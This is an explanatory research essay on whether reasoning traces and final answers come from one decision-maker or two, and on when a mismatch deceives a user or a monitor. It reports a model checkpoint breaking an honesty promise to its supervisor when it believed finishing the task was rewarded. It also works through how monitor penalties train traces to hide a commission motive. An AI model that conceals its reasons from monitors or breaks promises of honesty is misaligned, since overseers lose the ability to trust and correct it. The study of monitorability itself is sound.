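# Chain-of-thought reasoning and final answers: one decision-maker or two, and who is deceived when they disagree

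## What a reasoning trace is, who reads it, and what counts as deception

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps make up its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. The final answer is the text that goes to the user or the action that the model takes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all offer reasoning models. People who want to know why a model gave an answer often read its trace, as do monitors, the people or programs that check a model's text for signs of misbehaviour.

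Sometimes the trace leaves out whatever determined the answer, and sometimes the answer contradicts the trace. Whether either counts as deception depends on who reads which text, what purpose the model's behaviour serves, and whether one decision-maker wrote both texts or two did. Causal modelling gives this last question a fairly precise meaning.

### One set of weights, two texts

Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes the cycle that produces every token. The tokens so far determine the model's internal state, which determines a score for each token that could come next. A selection rule then picks either the token with the highest score or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The chosen token is added to the earlier ones, and the cycle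 repeats.

The model generates the trace and the answer through the same cycle. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes the process with two expressions. Given a prompt p, a model with weights θ draws a chain of thought c ~ p_θ(· | p) and then an answer a ~ p_θ(· | p, c). Both steps use the same weights, and the only difference is that the model conditions the answer on the trace as well as the prompt.

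Training even teaches a model to separate its reasoning from its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the R1-Zero model received one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning between "think" tags. A simple rule checked the answers to mathematics problems. The developers avoided neural network scorers on these tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

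On hard problems, a model uses its trace as working memory. Within a single pass through a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier systems, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model can get information back to earlier layers only by writing a token and reading it again, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. A model may settle an easy question in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and the trace then contributes little to the answer. Even on a hard task, Korbak and colleagues warn, the trace may contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating reasoning happens outside it.

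The tokens fix a model's state, so they determine everything it carries from one step to the next. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game in which a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks what the number was. If the model always takes its top-scoring token until that last question and draws at random only for the reveal, the revealed number can vary from run to run. Yet every run was in an identical state before the reveal, so none had stored a number of its own. A model's report of an earlier choice can therefore be made up when the user asks. A reasoning trace avoids part of this problem because it comes before the answer, but the scores can still favour one answer before the reasoning begins.

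### Who sees which text

Most users never see a raw trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, any thinking text returned is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. Recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no thinking text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that its raw reasoning is also withheld, with summaries available on request. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the whole trace, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises against showing it to end users because it may contain harmful material or reveal instructions that the operator meant to keep private.

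A typical user reads the answer and perhaps a summary of the trace, which is a third text with a different writer from the trace and the answer. A trace cannot directly mislead a user who never sees it, but a bad summary can mislead that user about what an accurate trace says.

Monitors usually see more. Korbak and colleagues describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions, which the developer can block, replace with something safer or review in depth. Outside auditors often see less than the developer does. For *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) tried to collect traces from several commercial models but received only summaries from Gemini 3.1 Pro and, under the default settings, nothing from GPT-5.4.

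The remaining reader is the training grader, the rule or model that turns an output into a reward. R1-Zero's accuracy rule checked the final result and its format rule checked the tags around the reasoning, but neither checked the content of the reasoning. Under such rules, training shapes the trace mainly by reinforcing reasoning that helps reach rewarded answers. Developers can also reward or penalise the content of a trace, and rewards on the answer alone can change the trace because the same weights produce both. The section "Reasoning rewarded for passing a monitor" covers these training pressures.

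### Causal games

To say that one party deceives another, we have to specify what each knows, can do and stands to gain. A causal game shows all three in one diagram. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) built the framework by combining causal diagrams with game theory. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) had already used the same type of diagram for a single agent.

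A small example comes from Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A sender S may come under attack from a receiver R. The diagram has five variables:

- A circle marks a chance variable, X: S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1.
- Two squares mark decisions. S chooses whether to defend or retreat, and R chooses whether to attack.
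- Two diamonds mark utilities, one for each agent. A utility is the quantity that an agent's behaviour tends to increase.

Arrows show what depends on what. An arrow into a square is an information link, which means the agent knows the value at the arrow's start when it decides. Information links run from X to S's decision and from S's decision to R's decision. No link runs from X to R's decision, so R has to judge S's strength from what S does, which makes deception possible. S's utility depends on S's strength and both decisions, while R's utility depends on S's strength and R's own decision.

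The game specifies every variable except the decisions. Each agent specifies its own decisions by choosing a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for everything the agent might observe. The policies form a Nash equilibrium when no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

In the same notation, the prompt is a chance variable, the trace is a decision with a link from the prompt, and the answer is a decision with links from both. Hammond and colleagues say that an agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it has access to its earlier decisions and to everything it knew when it made them. The answer meets this condition because it has links from both the trace and the prompt. But the links would be the same if one agent had written the trace and another the answer, so we cannot tell from them how many agents there are. The next section describes a test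 for determining the number of agents.

### Belief, intention and deception

Sahbane and colleagues use a definition that Ward had developed earlier with Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt. A sender S deceives a receiver R about a proposition φ if

- S intentionally causes R's decision,
- R believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

The definition bases both belief and intention on behaviour, although the terms sound psychological. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. An agent that would act the same either way has no belief about φ in this sense.

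Intention is harder to define. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) start with an informal test: an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to produce that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have left the garage alone if he had been going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get it. But he would still have lit the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even though he foresaw that he would.

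The formal version compares the agent's policy π with a reference policy π̂ that it could have followed instead. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held at the values π would have produced],

where E[U] is expected utility and no smaller set of outcomes, or of circumstances in which to hold them fixed, would do. That last clause keeps out side effects like Alice's car. If securing Y for free removes the advantage of π over π̂, then Y was the reason for choosing π.

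An observer who does not know an agent's utility can run a behavioural version of the test by guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, the model urged them to call for emergency help. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised taking the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended its first reply to get the user medical help.

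They prove that the behavioural and formal versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its situation and changes policy only when the new one is strictly better. They acknowledge that it is unclear how closely a language model fits that description. They also restrict the definition to agents that make a single decision. A trace followed by an answer is two decisions, so to apply the definition to one agent that writes both, we have to treat its choice of an overall policy for the pair as the single decision.

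### The war game worked through

In the game above, S gains 2 if R does not attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. R gains 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose S always defends. R then learns nothing new from seeing S defend, and since S is strong nine times in ten, R does best not to attack. R's policy is to attack only if S retreats. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. The natural reference policy is the honest one, under which S defends when strong and retreats when weak. S's payoffs are as follows.

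| S's policy | R's policy | S strong | S weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | Attack only if S retreats | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | Attack only if S retreats | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest | Never attack (guaranteed) | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | Never attack (guaranteed) | 2 | 3 | 2.1 |

In one case in ten, S is weak but defends anyway, and R does not attack. R would do the same if it saw that S was strong, but would attack if it saw that S was weak, so it falsely believes that S is strong. When R is free to attack, always defending scores 2.9 for S and honesty scores 2.8, but when peace is guaranteed, honesty scores 3.0 and always defending scores 2.9. S therefore bluffs with the intention of keeping R from attacking.

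The remaining condition concerns what S believes. S defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not depend on whether it is strong, and by the behavioural test it does not believe that it is strong. (The paper has "weak" here, evidently a slip for "strong".) All the conditions therefore hold, and S deceives R. The definition evidently covers a sender who signals without regard to the truth as well as one who knows the truth and acts against it.

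The result depends heavily on the reference policy. If the only alternative were always to retreat, S would get 2.1 from guaranteed peace, less than the 2.9 it gets by defending, and the test would find no intention. R's "belief" also amounts to little more than acting on the odds. R would hold off every time even if it understood S's policy perfectly, because a defending S is still strong nine times in ten. Anyone who applies the definition to reasoning traces has to specify what the model could have written instead. The obvious candidate is a trace that names whatever actually drove the answer.

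Sahbane and colleagues also trained an agent to play S against a fixed R, and it learned to bluff. When they removed the arrow from S's decision to R's during training, so that S could no longer gain by influencing R, the agent learned the honest policy.

Some researchers define deception without referring to intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines it as a misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit, on the grounds that nobody has settled whether it is useful to ascribe intentions to language models. *AI Deception* (2025) similarly counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change what the receiver does in the sender's favour. These functional definitions are closer to intention-based ones than they sound, since intention in the sense of Ward and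 colleagues is itself a claim about how behaviour would change if circumstances did. They are easier to satisfy, though, because they do not require that the effect on the receiver was the reason for the signal.

A more serious difficulty is that the tests can change what they measure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Fixing an outcome for a language model usually means editing its prompt. In one of the trials by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the remark may have alerted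 the model to what the text was, or made it favour caution over helpfulness.

### Unfaithful traces and inconsistent answers

Two kinds of mismatch are easy to run together. Here is an invented example of each.

A shop's assistant model has a note in its instructions that laptop B earns the shop a higher commission. A customer asks whether to buy laptop A or laptop B. In its trace, the model compares battery life and weight and concludes that B is better, and its answer recommends B for those reasons. If the note is deleted and nothing else changes, the model recommends A. The trace is unfaithful because it does not report what produced the answer. Yet the answer follows from the trace, and nobody could spot the fault by reading the two.

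In the other example, a traveller asks whether the 14:10 train will reach the city in time for a 15:00 appointment. In the trace, the model calculates a 15:20 arrival and concludes that the train is too late, but it answers, "Yes, the 14:10 will get you there on time." The answer is inconsistent because it does not follow from the trace. The trace is also somewhat unfaithful because it omits whatever led to that answer, but here anyone who reads both texts can see that something went wrong.

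Santano distinguishes faithfulness from consistency by the evidence needed to assess them. Faithfulness takes an experiment, such as deleting the note, while consistency can be judged from the transcript. Both are separate from correctness. *Beg to Differ* (2025), a study of reasoning across languages, sorts responses by whether the answer is correct and whether the trace supports it, and all four combinations are possible. A trace can also change course partway through and still be consistent with its answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, a judge model compares the answer only with the trace's last judgment.

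Santano used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan transcripts from safety evaluations and found inconsistency in 0% to 26% of them. On open-ended moral questions, the rate was about 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. On multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's own training, it was 15% for DeepSeek, 26% for Gemini and 7% for gpt-oss-120b. These rates include more than answers that contradict their traces. Only one of the six categories, "reasoning reversal", matches the train example, and others cover reasoning that is thin, muddled or absent. The 26% is also based on summaries of Gemini's reasoning, which may look thin or disconnected where the full trace would not. There seems to be good evidence that the problem exists, but much weaker evidence of how common it is.

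### Three verdicts on a mismatch

**The user is deceived** if the definition holds with the user as R. The signal has to be something the user sees, normally the answer. In the train example, the traveller comes to believe a falsehood and acts on it, but it remains open whether the sender meets the definition's conditions. Suppose a rail company had trained the model to sell tickets. If the model would give the right arrival time to a traveller who had already bought a ticket, then it gave the false answer to make the sale. The sender must also not believe that the train arrives on time. The trace looks like good evidence that it doesn't believe this, but only if the same agent produced both the trace and the answer.

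**The monitor is deceived** if the definition holds with the monitor as R and the trace as the signal. For example, a monitor that blocks recommendations driven by commission might read a trace about battery life and weight, conclude that the commission played no part, and let the recommendation through. It would then hold a false belief, but that alone doesn't mean it was deceived. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision to that outcome and on to its utility. If the monitor's ruling affects nothing that the trace-writer's behaviour serves, the monitor is mistaken but not deceived. Because intention depends on the agent's own model of its situation, the chain has to exist in that model, whether or not the real monitor can block anything. The matching experiment would guarantee approval in advance and check whether the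 commission then appears in the trace.

The mismatch is an inconsistency rather than deception if any of the conditions fails for both readers. The sender may share the false belief, or the receiver may never act on the text. Often the missing condition is intention. Shkolnikov describes a machine in which one coin flip determines whether it will trade on inside information and another determines whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but what anyone would believe has no effect on the second coin. A language model can produce something similar by accident. If the scores in the train example strongly favoured "No" but the random draw landed on "Yes", the model ranked the true answer higher and the draw introduced the falsehood. The traveller still misses the appointment. Santano stresses that, whatever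 the cause, an evaluator who takes the trace as evidence of how the model decides is measuring the wrong thing.

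## Actor and critic: how a causal test separates one decision-maker from two

The arrows between prompt, trace and answer are the same whether one agent wrote both the trace and the answer or two did. To count agents, we need to know how each decision would change if its consequences changed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

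A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who only watched the firm and the rock might think that both were pursuing a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that an earlier definition can lead to the same mistake. It counts a system as an agent if naming its goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour, so it can include the rock. It also works poorly for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because that behaviour is already too short to compress.

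### Mechanism variables

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75 and is on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not.

A causal game for the mouse has arrows from D to X and from X to U. It shows what the mouse's choice affects, but not how the mouse would respond if the ice or the placement of the cheese changed. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every variable V a mechanism variable Ṽ, which determines how V depends on the variables with arrows into it. X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, Ũ is the rule for placing the cheese, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule.

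The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

- going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7
- going left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.3

If q falls to 0.1, the two figures swap, so a mouse that knows about the change goes left. They also swap if p falls to 0.25, because the mouse is then more likely to reach the right-hand square by aiming left. The mouse's decision rule responds to both changes, so arrows run from Ũ and from X̃ to D̃.

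The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions that agents know about before they choose their policies, which in effect give them a slightly different game, from interventions that come too late for them to react. We can draw this distinction with a mouse by repeating the trial many times. If we move the cheese in every trial, we change the mechanism Ũ, and the mouse can learn from it. If we move it in one trial, after the mouse has formed a habit, we change only U.

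The mouse adapts to the ice only because its position determines whether it eats. If the experimenters handed out cheese regardless of where the mouse ended up, it would have no reason to care how slippery the floor was, and the arrow from X̃ to D̃ would disappear. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ would remain. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow like this terminal. A terminal arrow from W̃ to Ṽ has to pass two checks:

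- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects anything downstream, which shows that W matters for its own sake.
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V no longer affects anything downstream, which shows that V was adapting because of its consequences.

### From experiments to a count of agents

Algorithm 1 in the paper finds the arrows. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, the experimenter holds all variables outside the pair fixed, varies one of the two, and draws an arrow if the other changes. The experimenter then runs the two checks on every arrow between mechanisms.

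Algorithm 2 turns the result into a causal game. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect their mechanisms, directly or through a chain, whichever way the arrows point. In the mouse example, D is a decision, U is a utility, X is a chance variable, and there is one agent.

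Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct game under five demanding assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every intervention, which no real mouse or language model does. Another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In the discussion under Kenton's online summary of the paper (2022), also titled *Discovering Agents*, his co-author Tom Everitt said the work's main value was conceptual clarification and called the practicality of the algorithms "almost irrelevant". Ryan Carey replied to the summary that anyone applying the definition to a physical system first has to decide what counts as a policy, such as whether a spinal reflex does, and he doubted that there is a right answer. Everitt agreed that the method needs a division between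 mechanisms and ordinary variables, but thought that repeated trials supply a natural one. Training a language model involves many repeated trials, so Everitt's reply seems fairly strong there.

### The actor-critic system

Actor-critic systems are a standard design in reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a system learns from rewards. The actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model a single step with six variables:

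- Q is the critic's output, a list with one estimated reward for each possible action.
- A is the action that the actor takes.
- S is the state that the action leads to.
- R is the reward in that state.
- Y = Q(A) is the critic's estimate for the action taken.
- W = −(R − Y)² is minus the squared error of that estimate.

The actor just follows the critic's advice, so its utility is Y. The critic tries to be accurate, so its utility is W.

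Suppose, for example, that two actions are worth 5 and 3. The critic estimates both correctly, and the actor takes the one worth 5. Then the world changes so that this action leads to a state worth only 2. If we hold the critic's rule fixed, the actor keeps taking the same action because Y is still 5. The critic's estimate is now off by 3, so W falls from 0 to −9. If we let the critic adapt, it lowers its estimate to 2, and the actor switches to the action worth 3.

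The critic therefore responds directly to a change in how actions lead to states, while the actor responds only through the critic, so the diagram has an arrow from S̃ to Q̃ but none from S̃ to Ã. The terminal arrows run from Ỹ to Ã and from W̃ to Q̃. Nothing connects these two arrows, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents, an actor with utility Y and a critic with utility W.

A coarser diagram of the same system shows only the action, the state and the reward, and it has one agent. The critic still exists, but its learning is now an unlabelled part of how changes in the state change the action. An experimenter who varies the rewards sees the action change in response, and concludes that a single agent chooses the action to increase the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate at different levels of detail.

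They reject a third diagram, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised with them privately in 2019. It treats the actor's choice as a chance variable, so that only the critic is an agent, and this gives the wrong answer about what the system is trying to influence. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. In a diagram with one agent, the variable has to lie on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. The critic's path runs from Q to Y to W and misses both the state, S, and the reward, R. We would have to conclude that the system is not trying to influence either one, even though the whole arrangement works to get reward.

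The critic influences the state by changing what the actor learns to do. That influence runs between mechanisms, so it does not appear in a diagram that shows only the six ordinary variables and treats one of the two learners as part of the environment. The test reveals the mistake because a terminal arrow runs into Ã, which makes A a decision. But the corrected diagram has two agents, and the incentive criterion works only for diagrams with one. Kenton and colleagues say that a suitable replacement would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, and they leave its development to others.

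In a response to *Discovering agents*, Roman Leventov modelled the one-step actor-critic algorithm from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook and concluded that, even in the detailed version, a single agent described it best. Kenton expects that a change in the level of detail will usually preserve whether a system contains any agency, but not the exact number of agents.

### Shared goals, missing variables and frozen policies

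The method miscounts agents that share a utility. Kenton and colleagues show this with an assistance game, in which a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it cannot observe directly. The human, who knows these preferences, makes two decisions, and the robot makes two after seeing what the human does. Both have the same utility, which is how well things turn out for the human. Terminal arrows therefore run from this utility to all four decision rules, and Algorithm 2 assigns all four decisions to one agent. Algorithm 1 draws the arrows correctly, so the error lies entirely in Algorithm 2's rule for grouping decisions into agents.

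They suggest checking for sufficient recall as a possible repair. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) defines an agent as having sufficient recall if the arrows between the mechanisms of its own decisions never form a loop. If we treated the human and the robot as one agent, those arrows would form a loop. The robot's best rule depends on the human's rule, because the robot has to work out what the human's moves reveal about the hidden preferences. The human's best rule also depends on how the robot will react. An agent that remembered everything it had known would not need to interpret its own earlier moves, so a loop suggests that there are two agents.

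The labels "decision" and "utility" also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In another of the paper's examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a manufacturer builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the diagram, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer adapts the blueprint to get the right kind of thermometer. These diagrams are consistent with each other because what a mechanism represents depends on the other variables in the diagram.

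Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take this conclusion further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices about where its boundary lies, which variables count as causes of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C could have the goal of setting the room to 20°C. They call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong here. If we want to know whether someone deceived a monitor, we have good reason to prefer a diagram that includes what the monitor read.

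The remaining limit concerns policies that no longer change. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an ordinary thermostat would carry on as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, they say, a trained reinforcement learning policy with fixed weights will not usually adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training with those effects would have produced a different policy. On this view, the agent is usually the policy together with its training.

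Language models blur this division. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that a language model can learn some things from its prompt, and treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A model with fixed weights can therefore change what it does when someone tells it that its actions have new consequences.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test trained models for something close to this. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the model's grader rewards. The fine-tuning did not reward any particular behaviour, so a difference between the copies would show how the model acts on its beliefs about its grader. In one task, the model could either keep a promise of honesty to its supervisor or break that promise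 in order to finish the job. A late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they claimed that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

By the end of that training run, the model's choice depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. This makes the model much closer to an agent in its own right than the thermostat is. However, the test changes the model's beliefs about the grader rather than the grader itself, and a model can hold a belief without acting on it sensibly.

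### Three ways to reward a trace and an answer

The example below extends Kenton and colleagues' test to reasoning traces, to which they do not apply it, and its numbers are invented. It treats the model and its training together as the agent, so changing a mechanism means changing a reward and retraining.

In the diagram, the trace T has an arrow from the prompt P, and the final answer F has arrows from both. A task grader scores the answer, giving G, and a monitor that reads only the trace gives a score M. There are three simple ways to use these scores:

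- **(a)** The task score G is the reward for both the trace and the answer.
- **(b)** The monitor's score M is the only reward for the trace, and the task score G is the only reward for the answer.
- **(c)** The developers add G and M together and use the sum as the reward for every token in both texts.

The shop assistant in the earlier example has instructions that note the higher commission on laptop B, and its trace can mention the commission or omit it. Suppose we fix the rule for the answer, so that the model recommends B 90% of the time after a trace that mentions the commission and 70% of the time after one that does not. The task reward is 1 for recommending B, and the monitor deducts 0.3 if the trace mentions the commission.

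With the shared task reward, mentioning the commission earns 0.9 on average and omitting it earns 0.7, so training favors traces that mention it. When only the monitor's score counts for the trace, mentioning the commission earns −0.3 and omitting it earns 0, so training favors traces that omit it. With the summed reward, mentioning it earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and omitting it earns 0.7 + 0 = 0.7, so training again favors traces that omit it.

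At this point, arrangements (b) and (c) have produced the same behaviour. The difference appears when we change the task reward and train again:

| Reward arrangement | B pays 1 | B pays 2 | A pays 1 instead | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Task score for both texts | Mention | Mention | Omit | One agent, one utility |
| (b) Monitor's score for the trace, task score for the answer | Omit | Omit | Omit | Two agents, one utility each |
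| (c) Sum of both scores for both texts | Omit | Mention | Omit | One agent, two utilities |

In (a), the trace responds to the task reward, because if the shop starts paying for A, a trace that steers the answer towards B lowers that reward. The answer also responds to the task reward, so terminal arrows run from G̃ to both T̃ and F̃, and there is one agent.

In (b), changing the task reward does not change the trace, because the trace's writer gets no reward from a sale. The trace would change if the monitor started to reward mentions of the commission. One terminal arrow runs from M̃ to T̃ and another from G̃ to F̃, and no terminal arrow connects the two pairs. This is the actor-critic pattern, in which two decisions affect each other but have separate utilities.

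In (c), the trace leaves out the commission to avoid the penalty, which loses some sales, but mentions it again when a sale is worth enough. Terminal arrows run into T̃ from both G̃ and M̃, but into F̃ only from G̃. Because the trace responds to both scores, these nodes are all connected and there is one agent with two utilities.

It may seem odd that the answer does not adapt to the monitor's penalty in (c), since the developers apply the summed reward to the answer's tokens as well. But by the time the model writes its answer, the trace is finished, and the penalty is the same whatever the answer turns out to be. Simple policy-gradient training nudges the model towards each answer f in proportion to the reward that followed. If π(f | p, t) is the probability of answer f given the prompt and the trace, the average push that the penalty M(t) gives to the answer rule is

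Σ_f π(f | p, t) · ∇log π(f | p, t) · M(t) = M(t) · ∇Σ_f π(f | p, t) = M(t) · ∇1 = 0.

The penalty adds noise to the answer's training but doesn't push it in any particular direction. The task reward does push the trace in a particular direction, because the trace comes first and affects which answer follows.

### How real training compares

Much current training is close to (a). In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several responses to each question, and each response gets an "advantage" based on how its reward compares with the others'. If two of four responses are correct, those two get a positive advantage and the other two a negative one. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) notes that every token in a response gets the same advantage, whatever its role in the reasoning. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) criticises this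 because some tokens matter more to the result than others.

Strictly speaking, even R1-Zero belongs under (c), since one of its two rewards depended on the tags around the reasoning. Its successor R1 is a clearer case because its developers added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a smaller model trained without this reward mixed languages more and more as training went on. When the reward was added, the language stayed consistent and performance in mathematics held up, but performance in coding fell slightly. We would expect an agent with two utilities to give up some task performance for a better-scoring chain of thought, but the loss was small, so this is rather weak evidence.

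Developers can also reward different stretches of text separately, as (b) requires. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to add, link and drop pieces of evidence before it answers. Each type of action has its own reward, which applies only to the tokens that produced the action. The answer earns 1 if it contains the correct text and 0 if not. This separates the incentives for the reasoning from those for the answer, although the evidence rewards do not come from a monitor looking for misbehaviour.

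Separate rewards do not guarantee separate decision rules, because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer. The test requires changing one rule while holding the other fixed, but an update that improves the answer may also alter the trace. A change in the trace caused by rewards for the output alone is called spillover. If spillover occurred even when nothing read the trace, the second check for a terminal arrow would fail, because the trace would be responding without having any consequences. That result is correct if spillover is the only reason the trace changes. But if the trace also helped earn the task reward, the check would delete a real connection, and the algorithm could miss that the trace is a decision.

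An experimenter could avoid part of this problem by training the trace and the answer separately. To test the trace, the experimenter could use a simple program to copy the trace's conclusion into the answer, so that no learned answer rule affects the result. To test the answer, the experimenter could supply traces written in advance and reward only what the model writes after them. Neither experiment shows how the two rules behave when the model learns them together, as it normally does.

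### Leaving the trace out

A diagram with only a prompt, an answer and a task score may be adequate for studying whether a model gives good answers. If a monitor reads the model's reasoning before deciding whether to let the answer through, the diagram also needs to include the reasoning trace. Deception requires a path of arrows from the sender's decision to the receiver's, and without the trace, no path runs from what the model writes in its reasoning to the monitor's decision. We could not state, let alone test, the claim that the model deceived the monitor through its trace. A finding of "no deception" would follow from our choice of variables, whatever the model had done.

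Including the trace as a chance variable does not help much. The monitor could form a false belief after reading it, but there would be no sender, because nobody would have written the trace for a reason. Treating the actor's choice as chance was the same mistake, and it hid the actor-critic system's influence on its reward.

Combining the trace and the answer into a single variable called "output" has a different drawback. The diagram can still represent an output that deceives a monitor, but it cannot represent a disagreement between the trace and the answer, which is the point in dispute. In the actor-critic system, by contrast, a coarser diagram made the influence on reward easier to see. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that represent what they care about and that they know how to measure and change. A trace meets this standard because it is easy to read and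 edit, although the rule that generates it is much harder to isolate.

### Why a shared reward is weak evidence of one agent

Arrangement (a) gives one agent, but it would do so for any two decision-makers with the same reward. A company could train one model to reason and a separate model to answer, reward both for correct answers, and still get one agent. Algorithm 2 already makes this mistake in the assistance game, where it treats the human and the robot as one agent.

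Game theorists often merge such players on purpose. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, describe a game in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails after the roll of a die. They win together if their choices match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. Because Alice and Bob share a goal, Gimbert and colleagues treat them as one player who may forget, before making Bob's choice, what she knew when making Alice's. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) also describes a team with limited communication as a single agent with an imperfect memory. Merging the players makes the problem convenient to solve and doesn't imply that Alice and Bob are one person.

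The check for sufficient recall separates the human from the robot, but it does not separate the trace from the answer. The best trace depends on how it will be used to produce the answer, so there is an arrow from F̃ to T̃. But the best answer to a given prompt and trace does not depend on the rule that produced the trace, at least for an ideal agent, because the prompt already contains everything the trace-writer knew. There is therefore no arrow from T̃ back to F̃, and no loop.

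The same check would also classify two separate models as one agent if the answering model read both the prompt and the trace. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) makes the general point that when all the members of a team have the same information, the single player who stands in for them has perfect recall. If we hid the prompt from the answering model, it would have to infer the prompt from the trace, and its best rule would then depend on how the trace-writer expressed things. The loop would appear, and the check would indicate two agents. So the check detects missing information, and it would indicate two agents even for a single model if someone deleted the prompt halfway through.

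Better evidence would come from looking for consequences that influence only the trace or only the answer. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's coherence by how similar its goals are across its decisions. The belief-changing method of Højmark and colleagues could measure this. One pair of copies of a model would read opposite claims about what a monitor of the trace rewards, and another pair would read opposite claims about what the task grader rewards. If the first pair differed only in their traces and the second only in their answers, that would be evidence for two agents, even if the model had been trained on a single reward.

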